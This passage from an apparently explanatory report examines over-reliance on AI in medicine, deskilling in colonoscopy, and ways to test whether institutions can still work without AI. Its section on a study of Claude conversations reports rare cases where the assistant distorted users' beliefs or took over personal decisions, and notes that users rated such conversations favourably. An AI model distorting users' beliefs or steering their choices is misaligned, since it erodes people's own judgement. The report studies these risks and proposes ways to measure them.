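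Medical studies show that doctors can trust AI too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even doctors trained in the strengths and weaknesses of AI followed bad advice. These studies were small or had weak designs. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access must have ignored a lot of good advice or never asked for it. Encouraging them to override the AI more often would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

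Very short decision times are easier to interpret than longer ones. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software behind these decisions compared diagnoses with lists of approved procedures and was much simpler than current AI. Cigna defended it as a way to speed up routine payments. Still, nobody can review a medical case in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature was little evidence that a doctor had made the decision.

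Less human involvement can also be an improvement. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. Their reading workload was 44% lower. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but a hospital would need a good reason to forgo results like these. Such gains make further delegation likely, and they also mean that a fall in human involvement does not by itself show harm.

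### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before and after the centres began using it. Sánchez reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors but was not randomised, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

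A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether doctors can go back to working without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

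| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but Pedersen and colleagues found no clear lasting gain or loss of skill in either group. The 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before AI, the group's figure would still have risen to 35.8%.

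The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. AI is especially helpful with small growths, so doctors could have become worse at finding those without affecting the Norwegian figures. The results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall in detection rate of up to about five percentage points. And the doctors aimed for only about 100 examinations each with AI, a small number compared with how many they do in a career.

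### Disempowerment in private conversations

Research on how people use chatbots mostly concerns personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

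A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

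Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but confusing "moderate" with "severe" would still pass that test. The study could also have missed real cases, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and so could not identify a user who regretted following Claude's advice and never mentioned it.

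In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users or in who chose to leave a rating. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so an institution that judged its AI by staff satisfaction could get good scores while its staff were giving up their own judgement. But the study provides no direct evidence about institutions, and a ministry's decisions are very different from advice about a break-up.

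### Rehearsing work without AI

The table applies the five-part test to four possible indicators of human control. Unassisted performance is how well staff do the work without AI.

| | Coalition counts | Override rate | Planted errors caught | Unassisted performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the skill the institution depends on | No, only voting power | No | Skill at checking | Skill at the work itself |
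| Results by group and place | Possible | Possible | Possible | Some medical studies |
| Exposure paired with outcomes | Missing | Missing | Small experiments | Colonoscopy studies |
| Independent access | Where voting rules are public | Institutions hold the data | Missing | Some medical registries |
| Trigger set in advance | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

How well staff perform without AI deserves the most weight, because the objection that people can take decisions back depends on it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The most direct way is to have staff work without AI for a short time and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier results. Similarly, since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it was concerned that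 heavy use of autopilots was eroding their skills.

A rehearsal of working without AI should measure how much work the remaining staff can handle, as well as how well each person does it. Suppose a benefits office has 50 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a day, or 1,000 in total. It introduces AI and keeps ten caseworkers. In a rehearsal, the ten are as fast and accurate as ever, but they can decide only 200 claims a day. If the office had to withdraw the AI and needed six months, or about 125 working days, to hire and train 40 more people, the backlog would grow by 800 claims a day and reach 100,000.

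An institution that wants to pass a rehearsal will choose its best staff and a quiet day, so an outsider should choose the date, the people and the cases. Rehearsals must also avoid harming anyone. Where AI is better than people at finding cancer, patients could die if it were switched off. Doctors could instead practise on old scans with known results, or record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The Norwegian national registry that supplied the colonoscopy data already records each doctor's results, so a regulator there could look for a decline without asking every hospital for new figures.

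A trigger could stop further staff cuts if unassisted accuracy fell 10% below its level before AI arrived, or if the remaining staff could no longer handle half of the urgent cases. The institution would then have to restore regular practice and pass another rehearsal before cutting more jobs. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. A minimum would be simpler to enforce than a trigger, but an institution could meet it by employing people who approve everything. Sahoo would require human deliberation for some important government decisions and accept that this is slower.

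Rehearsals can test only one institution at a time, and nobody can switch off AI across a whole economy to see whether people could still run it. At that scale, a useful leading indicator would be the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work, because it measures one of the main ways states depend on their people. Most rich countries already publish the figures needed to estimate it. The share can also fall because the population ages or the government cuts income tax, so researchers would need to check whether it falls fastest where AI replaces the most workers.
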